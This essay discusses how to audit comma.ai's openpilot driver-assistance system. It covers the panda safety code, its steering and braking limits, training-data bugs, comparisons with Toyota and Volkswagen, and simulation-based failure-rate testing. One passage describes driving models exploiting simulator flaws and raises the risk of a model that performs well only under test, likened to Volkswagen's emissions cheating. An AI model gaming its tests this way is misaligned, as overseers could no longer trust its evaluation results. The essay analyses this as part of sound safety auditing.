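The safety layer follows MISRA C:2012, a set of rules that restricts features of the C language that make mistakes easy to make and hard to see. Automatic tools check every change for violations. Each supported car variant has its own tests, and together these tests must run every line of the safety code at least once. comma.ai also tests one of its checks by mutation, deliberately adding violations of the coding standard to see whether the checking tool reports them. *Welcome to panda* describes further tests on the physical microcontroller, including sending, receiving and forwarding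 messages.

An outsider can repeat the software tests by running a single script. This is much better evidence than a developer's statement that testing took place, but tests can run every line of code without checking every condition. A line that cancels control if the driver presses the brake or the cancel button counts as covered once a test presses the brake, even if no test presses the cancel button. The auditor should therefore delete one condition at a time from the safety rules and check that some test fails each time. This is manageable because the rules are mostly comparisons between a few numbers.

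comma.ai's wording about standards also needs care. The company says that it observes the guidelines of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, and that it develops openpilot "in good faith" to comply with US vehicle safety rules. Neither statement is a certificate from an outside body, and the same page disclaims any warranty.

An audit of the repository covers only the published code, which may not be the code in the car. For example, the panda has a mode that allows every message through. comma.ai disables this mode in release firmware, but an owner can compile and install a version with it enabled. The auditor therefore has to identify the build on the panda's microcontroller as well as the version on the main device.

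An auditor who has confirmed that pressing the brake ends all control in comma.ai's release can't assume the same of a fork. *Prohibited Safety Modifications*, the policy of a fork called sunnypilot, forbids changes that keep openpilot's control of acceleration and braking active after the driver presses the brake, but that rule doesn't mention steering. comma.ai tells developers of forks not to weaken driver monitoring or the checks for excessive steering and braking. A fork that changes the safety folder may not use the openpilot name and must still pass the full set of tests. The penalty for breaking these rules is a ban from comma.ai's servers, which doesn't stop the car from driving.

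### What 0.9 seconds leaves the driver

comma.ai's *Safety* page translates the steering limits into a single figure: at maximum actuation, the car needs 0.9 seconds to move 1 metre sideways. If the car starts out straight and its lateral acceleration a is constant, the sideways distance after time t is y = ½at². Rearranging gives

a = 2y / t² = (2 × 1) / 0.9² ≈ 2.5 m/s²

A lateral acceleration of about a quarter of gravity is what a car undergoes in a brisk corner, and is well within the grip of the tyres. At 30 m/s, the car would follow an arc with a radius of about 365 metres and cover 27 metres of road in 0.9 seconds. A typical American highway lane is 3.7 metres wide, which leaves a centred car a little under a metre on each side, so by the end of that time its wheels would be just over the line.

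The driver also needs time to undo the movement. By the time they react, the car has picked up sideways speed. If they steer back as hard as the system steered away, the car drifts the same distance again before the drift stops.

| Driver starts to steer back after | Sideways distance by then | Total sideways distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.3 m | 0.6 m |
| 0.9 s | 1.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 1.5 s | 2.8 m | 5.6 m |
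| 2.5 s | 7.7 m | 15.4 m |

To keep the total sideways movement under 1 metre, the driver would have to respond within 0.64 seconds, which is quick even with both hands on the wheel. An attentive driver can steer back harder than this and shorten the second half of the movement, but will probably still leave the lane. Whether that ends in a crash depends on what is in the next lane. If the driver looks at a phone for two and a half seconds, the car will be two lanes over before they react. Driver monitoring can't help at that point, because it works through escalating warnings. It can only reduce the chance that the driver is looking away when the fault begins.

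These are worst cases because the calculation assumes that the full sideways acceleration arrives at once, whereas the code also limits how quickly a command can build up. For Toyotas that take a steering angle rather than a torque, sideways acceleration can grow by an estimated 2.0 m/s² each second at 75 mph, according to a comment in the 2024 code. At that growth rate, j, the car moves a distance y = jt³/6 sideways in time t, so it takes 1.4 seconds to move the first metre. The auditor should do this calculation for each car, because half a second makes a large difference to the driver.

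*Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022) describes openpilot's design as giving a "1-second delay" before the car significantly leaves its path and requiring less than 3 newton-metres of extra torque to override the steering. "Delay" is a little misleading because the car begins to move sideways immediately, and the driver has to notice, decide and act within that second.

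The limits also come from standards that assume an attentive driver. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), the lane-keeping standard ISO 11270, covers systems that help a driver stay in lane and excludes automatic driving. ISO has since listed it for revision. Meeting its limits is good evidence that an attentive driver can correct the steering, but it provides very little evidence about whether a driver who has come to trust the system would do so.

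### Does safety depend on the neural network?

In an early post, comma.ai claimed that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network" and invited developers to change the models however they liked, as long as they left the panda code and the driver monitoring alone.

If the safety code is correct, the hardware works and the driver does their part, the limits set by the safety code hold for every possible set of model weights, including sabotaged ones. No amount of testing the driving model could establish that. This part of an audit therefore remains valid when comma.ai releases a new model, but lapses when the safety code, the firmware or the type of car changes.

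The conditions these rules depend on still need checking. The panda relies on the car's network to detect that the driver has pressed the brake, so a faulty brake signal would defeat the rule. Limits that vary with speed depend on an accurate speed reading, so the Ford safety tests compare two readings and allow a difference of at most 2 m/s.

The post also overstated its case. It said functional safety didn't depend on anything running on the EON, comma.ai's device at the time, yet its first safety principle was driver attention, which software on the EON monitored. The claim fits the current page better, because the panda can enforce both remaining requirements. But those requirements protect people only if the driver is ready to act, and the company checks that mainly with a neural network.

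ISO 26262 defines "functional safety" narrowly, as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electronics. A driving model that fails to recognise a parked lorry may be running exactly as its developers built it, with no broken part or software bug. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards. The code does not support reading comma.ai's sentence as "the car is safe whatever the network does".

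### A missing brake command breaks no rule

The panda can let a command through or block it, but it can't replace a bad command with a good one. It can therefore keep the car from braking too hard but can't make it brake. comma.ai acknowledged this limit in an early post, telling developers that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option" and that drivers must never rely on the car to take or maintain an action.

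Suppose that a car is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stopped car in its lane. At the permitted 3.5 m/s², the distance and time it needs to stop are

d = v² / 2a = 30² / (2 × 3.5) ≈ 129 metres

t = v / a = 30 / 3.5 ≈ 8.6 seconds

At a steady 30 m/s, the car covers those 129 metres in 4.3 seconds. If openpilot starts braking only 80 metres away, it hits the stopped car at about 18 m/s, or 66 km/h, even braking as hard as the limit allows. The limit is useful because sudden hard braking for a shadow or a bridge could cause a crash from behind, but it also rules out a late emergency stop.

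If the driving model never commands braking, the panda has nothing to block. The messages could even command gentle acceleration towards the stopped car and stay within every limit. *Limitations* lists stationary vehicles in the lane, like those in the five crashes Lambert reported, among the things that can make openpilot's cruise control fail.

The driver is supposed to supply the missing braking. A person can brake much harder than openpilot is allowed to, perhaps at 8 m/s² on a dry road, which stops the car in 56 metres. Allowing 1.5 seconds to react adds 45 metres, so the driver has to recognise the problem at least 101 metres away. openpilot has to start braking at least 129 metres away to stop in time. A driver who waits until that point to see whether the system will brake has 28 metres, or about 0.9 seconds, to realise that it won't.

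Gentler braking gives the driver more warning when the car fails to brake. A system that normally brakes at 2 m/s² would start braking 225 metres away, and a driver who knew this would have about four seconds to notice that it hadn't. The way the car usually brakes therefore affects how well the driver can act as a backup. This braking style comes largely from the driving model or the speed controller, not from the safety layer.

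Steering has the same problem. On a bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car at 30 m/s needs 1.8 m/s² of lateral acceleration to stay in its lane. If the steering command stops and the car straightens out, it will be a metre off course in just over a second, nearly as quickly as under the largest permitted steering error. Blocking a steering command is therefore safe only if the driver is ready to take over the steering.

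A rule that forced the car to brake for an obstacle would require a component that perceives the road itself, because the panda receives the car's network messages but no camera images. comma.ai lists automatic emergency braking only among the longer-term plans for *opendbc*. Many cars have the carmaker's own version, and the auditor should check whether it still works with openpilot connected. The auditor can start with the list of the carmaker's messages that the panda drops, then test the car with a soft target on a closed track.

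## Faults that reading the code does not find

A reviewer can work out what the panda will do with any command because someone wrote the rule down. To confirm that braking ends control, the reviewer traces the brake signal to its origin and checks every line that changes controls_allowed. The conclusion covers every drive, including untested ones. comma.ai also has a tool that makes small changes to the safety code and checks whether a test fails, which takes 30 seconds according to *openpilot 0.11*.

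None of this works on the driving model. No line in the network's files corresponds to "brake for stopped vehicles", so a reviewer has no such line to trace or delete. Changing a single weight usually has no visible effect on the driving.

### The same code runs good and bad weights

Take a steering model with only one weight, w:

curvature = w × offset

Here the offset is the car's distance in metres to the right of the lane's centre, and a positive curvature turns the car left. The car steers back towards the centre when w = 0.001 and further away when w = −0.001, and the offset has no effect on steering when w = 0. The line of code is the same in all three cases, so someone who reads it without knowing w can't tell which way the car will go.

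openpilot's inference code, the code that runs the trained networks, is a much longer version of that line. It loads the weights, supplies the camera images, carries out the operations in a fixed order and passes on the result. If someone set every weight to zero, the code would still run, and the network would output the same path for every image.

Some owners change the weights without changing the code around them. FrogAi's *FrogPilot September-27th,-2025* (2025), the release notes for a fork of openpilot, describes a "Model Switcher" that lets the driver choose among several driving models. A review of the fork's code applies equally to all of them, so it can't show which ones drive well.

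The same notes describe a rare case in which a model's weakness led to a change in ordinary code. FrogAi cut the longest following distance drivers can select from 5 seconds to 3, because the model typically lost track of the car ahead beyond that. At 30 m/s, 3 seconds is 90 metres, and openpilot needs about 129 metres to stop for a stationary car within its braking limit. This is a developer's remark rather than a measurement, and many cars also have radar, so it doesn't establish that openpilot sees stopped cars too late. But it gives an auditor a distance to test. Someone who read only the new limit would probably have assumed it was for comfort.

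The model's weights determine how the car drives, within some limits that an auditor can find by reading the inference code. For example, the policy network receives only two seconds of scene descriptions, so it has no direct record of a cyclist who disappeared behind a van three seconds ago. The code also shows which outputs reach the controllers and which only appear on the screen.

### Six faults that comma.ai found in its own system

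Harald Schäfer, comma.ai's chief technology officer, has described six faults that made openpilot drive badly. The company's home page, *make driving chill*, lists the account as "Bugs that broke driving: Machine Learning edition" and dates it to 16 September 2026. Schäfer thinks most improvements in openpilot's driving came from finding plain bugs, not from better algorithms.

Several of the bugs were in the ground truth, the answers that training treats as correct, so a network learns to reproduce the errors too.

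| Symptom | Cause | Where the cause lay | Could a reader of the published code alone have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car drifts to the right | Gyroscope error that changed as the device warmed up | Ground truth | No |
| Car leaves clearly marked lanes in bright daylight | Sunlit reflections on the bonnet, labelled as lane lines | Ground truth | No |
| Car cuts across the inner line in long bends at night | Motion estimates that relied on edges lit by the headlights | Ground truth | No |
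| Blurred images when the car brakes or accelerates | Focus correction designed for an earlier phone | Software in the car | Yes, with the right phone to test it on |
| Car keeps its starting speed on an empty highway | Simulator that didn't tie pitch to acceleration | Training simulator | No |
| Worse outputs in the car than in training | Different padding around the images | Mismatch between the car's software and the training pipeline | Only the car's half of it |

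Schäfer picked these faults for entertainment value, so the one in six found in the published code is not an estimate of how often that code is to blame. But they show that a fault in any of these places can cause bad driving even when the code in the car does what its developers intended.

The rightward drift dates from 2017, and comma.ai's staff knew about it for months before they could explain it. They were training the network to predict the path the car would take. A program called a localizer worked out the correct path from recorded sensor data, including gyroscope measurements of how fast the phone was turning. Gyroscopes usually register a little rotation even when they are still. The phone's Android software corrected for this whenever the phone was at rest. Once the car set off, the phone warmed up and the error changed, but the phone never came to rest again, so the software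 did not update the correction.

Even a small error of this kind matters. If the gyroscope is wrong by ω and nothing else corrects it, a car travelling at speed v appears to move sideways by

y = ½vωt²

A gyroscope error of 0.05 degrees per second, for example, would shift the computed path of a car travelling at 30 m/s by about a third of a metre in five seconds. Collecting more data wouldn't have averaged the error out, because the gyroscopes on all the devices responded to heat in a similar way.

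The company's tests at the time couldn't reveal the drift either. comma.ai had no simulated driving tests. Its only training metric compared the network's predictions with the ground truth, so a network that copied the skewed paths perfectly would have received the best possible score.

The false lane lines came from a weakness that comma.ai's founder, geohot, had already noticed. He explained that a simple sensor measures the steering angle, but "lane lines" have no clear definition, so someone has to decide what counts as one. In certain light, the sun produced a bright white patch on the bonnet, which comma.ai's labelling software mistook for a lane marking just ahead of the car. Because the patch appeared in frame after frame, the software reconstructed a line down the middle of the lane, and the driving model learned to detect that line too.

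In 2019 openpilot still relied on lane lines to steer. According to geohot, the first version corrected its steering using the average position of the left and right lines. In a lane 3.7 metres wide, the lines are 1.85 metres either side of a centred car, so they average to zero. If the network puts the right-hand line in the middle of the lane, the average moves 0.9 metres to the left, and a car that followed it would have its left wheels on the real left-hand line. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong with this rule, because averaging the two lines is a sensible way to find the centre of a lane.

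A high average score can hide a fault that affects only a few images. If sunlight spoiled one image in 200, a detector could get all of those images wrong and still score 99.5 per cent. In the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, Pappas, a committee chair, says that 95 or 97 per cent may satisfy machine-learning researchers, but engineers want no more than one error in a billion from safety-critical systems.

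Like the drift, the night-time fault began in the localizer. The localizer estimated the car's motion partly by tracking distinctive points from one camera frame to the next, assuming they were fixed to the world. On a dark road with a long continuous line, it picked edges where the headlight beam fell on the paint, and those edges moved with the car. With little else in view to track, the localizer computed paths that ran too far towards the inside of bends, and the model learned to drive them. Complaints arrived in October 2020. comma.ai made the tracking better at rejecting misleading points and then retrained the model.

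The speed fault lay in the simulator. A real car's nose dips when it brakes and lifts when it accelerates, and a network can detect this movement, though it is slight even in an emergency stop. comma.ai's simulator changed the car's speed without the matching change in pitch, and the driving model learned to exploit the difference. Schäfer doesn't explain how. One plausible explanation is that the re-rendered video still contained the original car's pitching, which revealed what the human driver had done. Developers had already noticed that the model learned to brake and accelerate only if they added a lot of random pitch to the simulation. This is consistent with the explanation, since random pitch would mask such a clue.

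comma.ai tested the repair by starting the model at various speeds on an empty highway to see whether it settled at a sensible one. Before the repair it did so in 0 of 9 runs, and afterwards in 2 of 6. Those numbers are weak evidence by themselves. If the repair had done nothing and two of the 15 runs were simply going to succeed, the chance that both would fall among the six later ones is

(6/15) × (5/14) ≈ 0.14

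or about one in seven. Four of the six runs still failed, too. The physical reasoning behind the repair is more convincing than the count.

Comma.ai made the padding error four times. Some cameras and mountings produced a smaller image than the network expected, so the software had to fill in a border. In one version, training repeated the pixels at the edge of the image, while the software in the car filled the border with zeros, which show up as green. Either method is acceptable if training and the car both use it. A reader of the published code would have seen a reasonable way to pad an image and could not have known that training did it differently. An auditor who has the weights can run the same recordings through the network with each kind of border and compare the predicted paths.

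Only the focus fault lay wholly in software on the device. A phone camera's lens sits on a spring, so hard braking can shift it out of focus. comma.ai wrote a correction for the OnePlus phones it used in 2019, then switched to LeEco phones, which didn't need one. On the LeEco phones, the correction itself caused blur. Schäfer's comparison images date from December 2021, so the correction was probably still in use in July 2021, when comma.ai released the version that Fontana (2021) reviewed. Fontana counted more than 230 contributors and 50,000 lines of code. Because the code was public, many people could have found the bug, but they would have had to check the code against a particular lens.

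### Getting from a symptom to its cause

comma.ai solved the lane-line and night-time faults in much the same way. Staff collected complaints, looked for what the drives had in common, such as bright sun or long bends in the dark, and then examined the ground truth for similar scenes. An outsider with the weights and enough video can do everything except the last step.

That step matters because the same symptom can have more than one cause. comma.ai also traced turn-cutting to its simulator, which had simplified how a car moves sideways in a bend, a motion that depends on details such as tyre stiffness and centre of gravity. Improving the simulator and the steering planner reduced the average turn-cutting bias by about 40 per cent. An auditor who saw openpilot cut a corner couldn't have told whether the cause was the simplified simulator or a localizer misled by headlights, though testing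 by day and by night would have offered a clue.

Poor highway speeds also have two published explanations. Schäfer attributes the problem to the missing pitch, while *openpilot 0.11* attributes it to a simulator that could show only small changes in speed. Both may be right. Measuring how much each fault contributed would require retraining the model with only one of them fixed.

Other faults affect only some cars. comma.ai's simulator relied on a network that estimated height and was trained only on cars lower than 1.55 metres, so the simulation was less accurate for taller vehicles. In version 0.9.1 comma.ai added taller vehicles to the training data, which halved the bias and improved driving in tall cars. An auditor reading the driving code in earlier releases would have found no reason to test a van separately from a saloon.

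Release notes sometimes show that a fault of this kind existed. *openpilot 0.10* reports better detection of the car ahead after changes to training, and the change list in *0.10.0 Release* includes "Low-speed lead car ground-truth fixes". The answers used to train the model on slow cars ahead had therefore been wrong in some way. An outsider can't tell how wrong they were, or whether the error extended to stopped cars. An auditor of the five crashes under investigation should ask comma.ai what the entry refers to, although it isn't evidence of a link to those crashes.

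The device's own error reports are little help in finding faults like these. comma.ai's reliability report on version 0.8.15 covered 9,975 hours of engaged driving and listed 13 kinds of unplanned shutdown, including low memory, overheating and errors on the car's network. That version cut corners in sharp turns, but this fault would not have appeared under any of the 13 kinds. The software can detect a crashed process, but it has no independent measure of where the car should have gone.

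comma.ai's move away from hand-coded planning in the car also put some possible faults out of a reader's sight. In a release before 0.10, the company moved the steering planner into the tools that produce the ground truth and trained the model to output the finished path. From then on, an outsider could see a bug in the planner only through its effect on the driving.

Outsiders find errors in training data when it is public. According to VentureBeat's *Report popular autonomous vehicle data set contains critical flaws*, Brad Dwyer, founder of the computer-vision company Roboflow, examined a public set of 15,000 driving images and found that about 5,000 had missing labels, including labels for thousands of vehicles and hundreds of pedestrians. He did not need access to any company's neural network. Nobody outside comma.ai can make the same check on the 2.5 million minutes of video behind openpilot's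 simulator.

Access to the pipeline wouldn't make the cause of a fault obvious. comma.ai had all its own data and code in 2017 and still took months to explain the drift. *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* (Jaeger, 2023) makes a similar point about research systems tested in the CARLA simulator. Their scores rose from under 20 to over 70 in two years, and researchers didn't fully understand why, because the systems differed in both method and training data. Retraining with one change at a time would separate their effects, but it is expensive.

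### Toyota's throttle code

Competent reviewers can disagree even about conventional code. After many Toyota owners reported unintended acceleration, the US road-safety regulator asked NASA whether the cars' electronics could be the cause. NASA's engineers analysed the throttle software and said in 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that could have caused the large throttle openings in the owners' reports. They added that this didn't prove that no such fault existed.

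Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs in a case against Toyota over a fatal crash, told an Oklahoma jury in 2013 that corrupted memory could stop one of the tasks in the car's software and leave the throttle open, and that the backup checks might not catch it. He said NASA had wrongly believed that the car's memory had hardware to detect such corruption. Toyota disputed the findings, and the jury found the company liable.

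The reviewers had different amounts of time, different information about the hardware, and different questions to answer. NASA was looking for a fault that would explain the reports, while Barr had to show that the software was defective and could have caused one crash. Two audits of openpilot could easily reach different conclusions for the same reasons, so auditors should record their assumptions about the device as well as which files they read.

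If the disputed behavior comes from a model's weights, the two sides have less to argue from. Barr could describe a sequence of events, from a corrupted memory location to a stopped task to an open throttle, and Toyota's engineers could challenge each step. An expert on a driving model can show that it misses a stopped lorry in certain images, and the other side can answer with images in which it brakes correctly. To get further, they have to agree on which images represent real driving conditions, which they can't determine by reading the code or the weights.

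A driving model's failure can be easier to investigate after a crash than a fault in Toyota's software. Corrupted memory usually disappears when the computer restarts, which may leave an investigator with nothing to examine, but a model's weights stay the same. If the device's recordings survive, an auditor can run the same release on the camera images from the last seconds before the crash and should get very nearly the same outputs. This can establish whether the model failed to output a braking request, even if it can't explain why.

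### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official laboratory tests for years while emitting far more nitrogen oxides on the road. The tests followed a fixed schedule of speeds, which the engine software could detect. Outside engineers found the higher emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating in 2015.

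Security researchers later extracted the firmware from engine computers and located the logic. It checked the distance the car had covered since starting against stored curves that matched the official test schedule. The engine kept its emissions low while a drive stayed within the curves, but the software could switch to a dirtier setting once the drive left them.

The curves were stored as data, separately from the code. The same program with different curves wouldn't have recognised the test, so even in this case someone who read only the program couldn't have been sure what it did. But the researchers could plot the curves beside the test schedule and see that they matched. A driving model that had learned to recognise a test would have no such curves to plot, and the ability would probably be spread across many weights.

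Developers could unintentionally train a driving model that performs well only in tests. When comma.ai's driving models exploited flaws in the simulator, they learned to drive well under conditions that existed only in the simulator. A test in the same simulator could reward that behavior, much as official emissions tests passed Volkswagen cars whose software fully controlled emissions only during testing.

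The road measurements came before the firmware analysis. An auditor of a driving model can work in the same order, first looking for differences between how a release drives in the developer's tests and how it drives elsewhere, then tracing them to their source inside the network. This tracing is harder than reading firmware, and the methods for it are less reliable.

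## Testing the closed model in simulation

An auditor can't make traffic stop suddenly in low sun ten thousand times on a public road to see how openpilot responds. In a simulator, this takes only computing time and nobody gets hurt. The auditor feeds simulated camera images to the whole driving system, passes its commands to a simulated car, and uses the car's new position to render the next image. Engineers call this closed-loop testing. It treats the system as a black box, so it works even on a network that nobody can explain.

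### From single drives to a failure rate

Norden and colleagues gave the test a simple mathematical form. A scenario X describes one short drive completely: the weather, the starting position and speed of every car, and how the other drivers behave. The auditor draws X at random from a model of ordinary traffic, P₀, in which common situations turn up often and odd ones seldom. The simulator runs the drive with openpilot in control and returns a single score, f(X), which is low when the drive was dangerous. The auditor wants the probability of a score below some threshold γ:

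p = P₀(f(X) < γ)

A common choice for f is the shortest time-to-collision during the drive, meaning the time until two cars would touch if both kept their speed and direction. Any single score misses some failures. For example, a car that drives into a ditch may never have come close to another vehicle, so it would still get a good time-to-collision score.

Researchers use the same simulators to find any failure, to find the most likely failure, and to estimate how often failures happen, so the results are easy to mix up. Suppose a driving model crashes in one out of 15,000 ordinary drives because of heavy rain, in one out of 30,000 because of low sun, and in one out of 10 billion because three other drivers swerve at the same moment. A search for any failure, which researchers call falsification, might return the three swerving drivers, because it ignores how likely each failure is. A search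 for the most likely failure returns the rain. An estimate of the failure rate adds up all three and gives about one in 10,000. Researchers need this estimate, not just a collection of crash videos, to claim that the failure rate is below a stated number.

*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review written with industry practitioners, describes AutoFuzz, a falsification tool that repeatedly modifies valid scenarios and uses a neural network to select the ones most likely to produce a new kind of traffic violation. The practitioners found it promising but couldn't yet use it at scale because many of their scenarios are recordings that they can't freely alter.

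### Why plain sampling takes a million runs

The obvious way to estimate p is to run N random scenarios, count the failures and divide by N. Each run fails with probability p, so the estimate has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. For a rare event the auditor cares about the error relative to p itself:

e = √(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(N·p))

Solving for N gives

N = (1 − p)/(p·e²)

If the model fails with probability p = 0.0001 and the auditor wants a relative error of 10 per cent, the number of runs needed is N = 0.9999/(0.0001 × 0.01), or roughly a million. The precision depends on the number of failures observed, and an error of 10 per cent takes about 100 of them. If each run lasts 10 seconds, a million runs amount to about 116 days of simulated driving. A model that is ten times safer needs ten times as many runs, and the auditor has to repeat the runs for each release.

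Adaptive multilevel splitting avoids most of this by approaching the rare event in stages, each of which is common:

1. Draw a set of scenarios from the traffic model, run them all and sort them by score.
2. Discard the safer half. The score at the dividing line becomes the first level, L₁.
3. Refill the set with copies of the survivors, picked at random.
4. Change each copy a little, perhaps by moving a car or lowering the sun, and run it again. Accept or reject the change by a rule that keeps the score below the level and keeps the mix of scenarios true to the traffic model. (The rule is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo.)
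5. Sort and discard again, with a lower level each time, until the level reaches γ.

The failure probability is then the product of the fractions found along the way:

p = P(f < L₁) × P(f < L₂ | f < L₁) × … × P(f < γ | f < L_K₋₁)

Each factor except the last is about a half, and a few hundred runs are enough to estimate a probability of that size fairly well. A probability of 1 in 10,000 lies between thirteen halvings (1 in 8,192) and fourteen (1 in 16,384), so it takes 14 levels, the last of which stops at γ. If failures become ten times rarer, the auditor needs only three or four more levels.

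Suppose the auditor starts with 1,000 scenarios and reruns 500 after each of the first 13 levels, for a total of 7,500 runs. In an ideal case, the relative error is about 12 per cent, and plain sampling would need around 100 times as many runs to match it. The gains are smaller in practice because copies of the same survivor resemble one another. The method can also miss a whole type of failure if none of the starting scenarios leads towards it.

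### openpilot in the CARLA simulator, 2019

Because comma.ai had published openpilot's code, Norden and colleagues could rebuild the system to drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their fork, TestPilot, replaced the device's camera driver with one that accepts images from any source. It took its clock from the simulator and ran the control programs in a fixed order to make results easier to repeat. The team left out the part of openpilot that corrects steering and throttle 100 times a second. The simulator, which ran at 20 steps a second, did the fine tracking instead.

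Outsiders can now start testing in simulation more easily. *openpilot in simulator*, an older comma.ai page, documents an official bridge to CARLA, and the current openpilot repository includes a link to MetaDrive.

The test put six cars on about a kilometre of highway with one bend, and openpilot drove one of them for up to 10 seconds. All six started at 15 to 25 m/s, and each scenario had its own cloud, rain, surface water and sun height. A neural network trained to imitate human highway drivers controlled the other five cars, and the team varied 404 of its weights between scenarios to produce different driving styles. In total, 426 numbers defined each scenario.

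The team counted a drive as a failure if the time-to-collision fell below 0.1 seconds, which includes crashes and the closest near misses. About one drive in 10,000 failed. At an average of 20 m/s, a 10-second drive covers 200 metres, so the rate is about one failure per 2,000 km (1,250 miles).

Splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by up to a factor of ten compared with plain sampling. Plain sampling did better for milder events, those with a time-to-collision above 0.8 seconds. The team then trained a second network to generate scenarios like the failures that splitting had found. Sampling from this network, with a correction for how unusual its scenarios were, took about a hundredth as many simulations as plain sampling to reach the same precision.

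The failures fell into four groups, by weather (sun or rain) and closing speed (low or high). In heavy rain, openpilot misidentified the lane boundaries. In direct sun, it failed to detect a blue car ahead and rear-ended it. Under the team's traffic model, a typical rain failure was twice as likely as a typical sun failure.

One of the sun crashes happened even though neither the vision network nor the planner failed badly on its own. Before the glare, the network located the car ahead with little uncertainty. Once the sun hit the camera, the network's output correctly showed that the position had become very uncertain, but its best guess had shifted well forward. The planner used that guess, planned a path that would have been safe if the guess were right, and accelerated into the car.

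Norden and colleagues based much of their case for black-box testing on failures of this kind. Separate tests of the vision network and the planner could have missed this one, and inserting test equipment between the parts can change how they fail. They also argued that black-box tests protect trade secrets, because the tester receives only one number per run, and that this would make manufacturers more willing to cooperate with regulators. Formal proofs, the main alternative, were not feasible for a complete system built around a deep network.

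The crash supports their argument for testing the whole system. But they explained it by reading openpilot's debug output, which a strictly black-box tester wouldn't have had. Now that the network also does the planning, that explanation would be much harder to find.

The rate of one failure per 1,250 miles is for a 2019 release, so an auditor can learn little from it about current ones. It was also uncertain at the time, because CARLA had no radar, which most cars with openpilot used, and the study left out the driver and the driver monitoring. In 2018, comma.ai had claimed one disengagement per hour, so people in real cars took over far more often than once in 1,250 miles.

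Under the study's formulas, rain fell in about 42 per cent of the scenarios. Since the failures clustered in rain and glare, a more typical mix of weather would probably have given a lower daytime failure rate. The sun never went below the horizon, so the study did not cover night driving. The traffic model matters even more. Every car started at 15 m/s or more, so no scenario began with a stopped vehicle in the lane, which is the situation in the crashes now under investigation.

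### Stopping for a stationary car

Weng, Zhu and Redmill (2022), in *A Formal Safety Characterization of Advanced Driver Assist Systems*, tested openpilot driving behind another car. They objected to summarizing a system's safety as a single rate, because a rate doesn't show which conditions are dangerous. Instead, they divided the possible starting conditions (the gap, openpilot's speed and the speed of the car ahead) into small cells and looked for an "almost safe" set of cells. No collisions occur within this set, and a drive that starts inside it has a probability below ε of leaving.

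The computer picks a cell at random and runs a drive from there. After a collision, it strikes out the cells that the drive passed through, along with others linked to them in earlier drives, and resets the count of clean drives to zero. It stops once N drives in a row have stayed inside the set. If the true probability of leaving were ε or more, the chance of N clean drives in a row would be at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. Requiring that chance to be no more than β gives

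N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, β is 0.05, and the formula gives 2.996/0.01005 ≈ 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 drives with no failures. This is far fewer than a million because it shows only that failures are rarer than 1 in 100. Showing that they are rarer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 drives with no failures, and even those give only an upper limit on the rate.

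For openpilot, the team chose ε = 10 per cent and 99.9 per cent confidence, which requires 66 clean drives in a row. They ran openpilot in the CARLA simulator behind a car holding a steady speed, with gaps of up to 30 metres and speeds of up to 15 m/s. Getting 66 clean drives in a row took about 700 runs on average, of which about 140 ended in collisions.

When the car ahead was stationary, openpilot hit it in nearly every run that started at 4.5 m/s (16 km/h) or faster. The braking limit of 3.5 m/s² can't be the main reason, because a car braking that hard stops from 4.5 m/s in 2.9 metres, and from 30 metres away it can stop from about 14 m/s. So in many of these runs openpilot had room to stop but either didn't detect the stationary car or didn't respond to it in time. Its default set speed was 25 mph, so a slower car would have sped up if openpilot registered no obstacle ahead.

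The study doesn't establish which part was at fault. The simulated images may have differed too much from real ones. The team also had to add extra processing for CARLA's radar data before openpilot could use it, and they point out that comma.ai didn't design openpilot for emergency collision avoidance. An auditor could narrow this down by giving the speed controller the true distance to the stationary car. If it then brakes in time, the fault lies in perception. This test still works on current releases in Chill mode, where a hand-written rule controls the following distance. In Experimental mode, the auditor would have to compare the network's acceleration output for real and simulated images of the same scene.

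Weng and colleagues also ran 48 standard scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, ten times each. In these scenarios, the car ahead is stationary, moving slowly or braking. Openpilot sometimes stopped safely and sometimes crashed from identical starting conditions, so a single pass is poor evidence of safety. A system that crashes in 30 per cent of runs has a 70 per cent chance of passing one run, but only about a 3 per cent chance of passing ten in a row.

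Maps of safe and unsafe cells can show patterns that a single rate hides. A simulated cruise control with automatic emergency braking had unsafe starting points even at long gaps, because it accelerated towards its set speed on the open road and then couldn't slow down in time. Its safe region was larger than that of a gently braking car-following model at short gaps, but smaller at long gaps.

### Corrupting the inputs on purpose

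Random traffic rarely produces a broken sensor, so some researchers falsify the inputs themselves and watch how the rest of the system responds. Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, did this 5,640 times with an early version of openpilot. The simulated car started at 60 mph and followed another car. The team falsified radar, camera or car-sensor data at moments that a hazard analysis had marked as dangerous, such as when the car was close to the one ahead and still gaining on it.

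The faults took effect in 3,678 runs, and 1,316 of those (35.8 per cent) led to a hazard, meaning too small a gap, a needless stop, or a departure from the lane. Openpilot gave no alert in 30.5 per cent of the hazards. When it did, the average warning time ranged from 2.7 to 6.1 seconds depending on the scenario, while a typical driver takes 1.8 seconds to react.

The percentages overstate how much guided timing helped, because they count only the runs where a fault took effect. Faults injected at random moments took effect in every run and caused hazards in only 29 per cent of them. Over the same number of runs, random timing still produced more hazards than guided timing, 1,634 compared with 1,316.

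The team had no source code for the vision system, so they built a lane detector as a stand-in. Simulated rain led to hazards in 93 per cent of the runs where it took effect, and simulated fog led to none. Because these results come from the stand-in, they can't be read as findings about openpilot's network.

The results for the published control code are much more useful. When the team falsified the predicted path, 539 of 540 active faults led to a hazard, so the code had no effective way to reject a wrong path. False distances from the camera did no harm because the speed control relied mainly on radar. For the same reason, the camera couldn't make up for a faulty radar.

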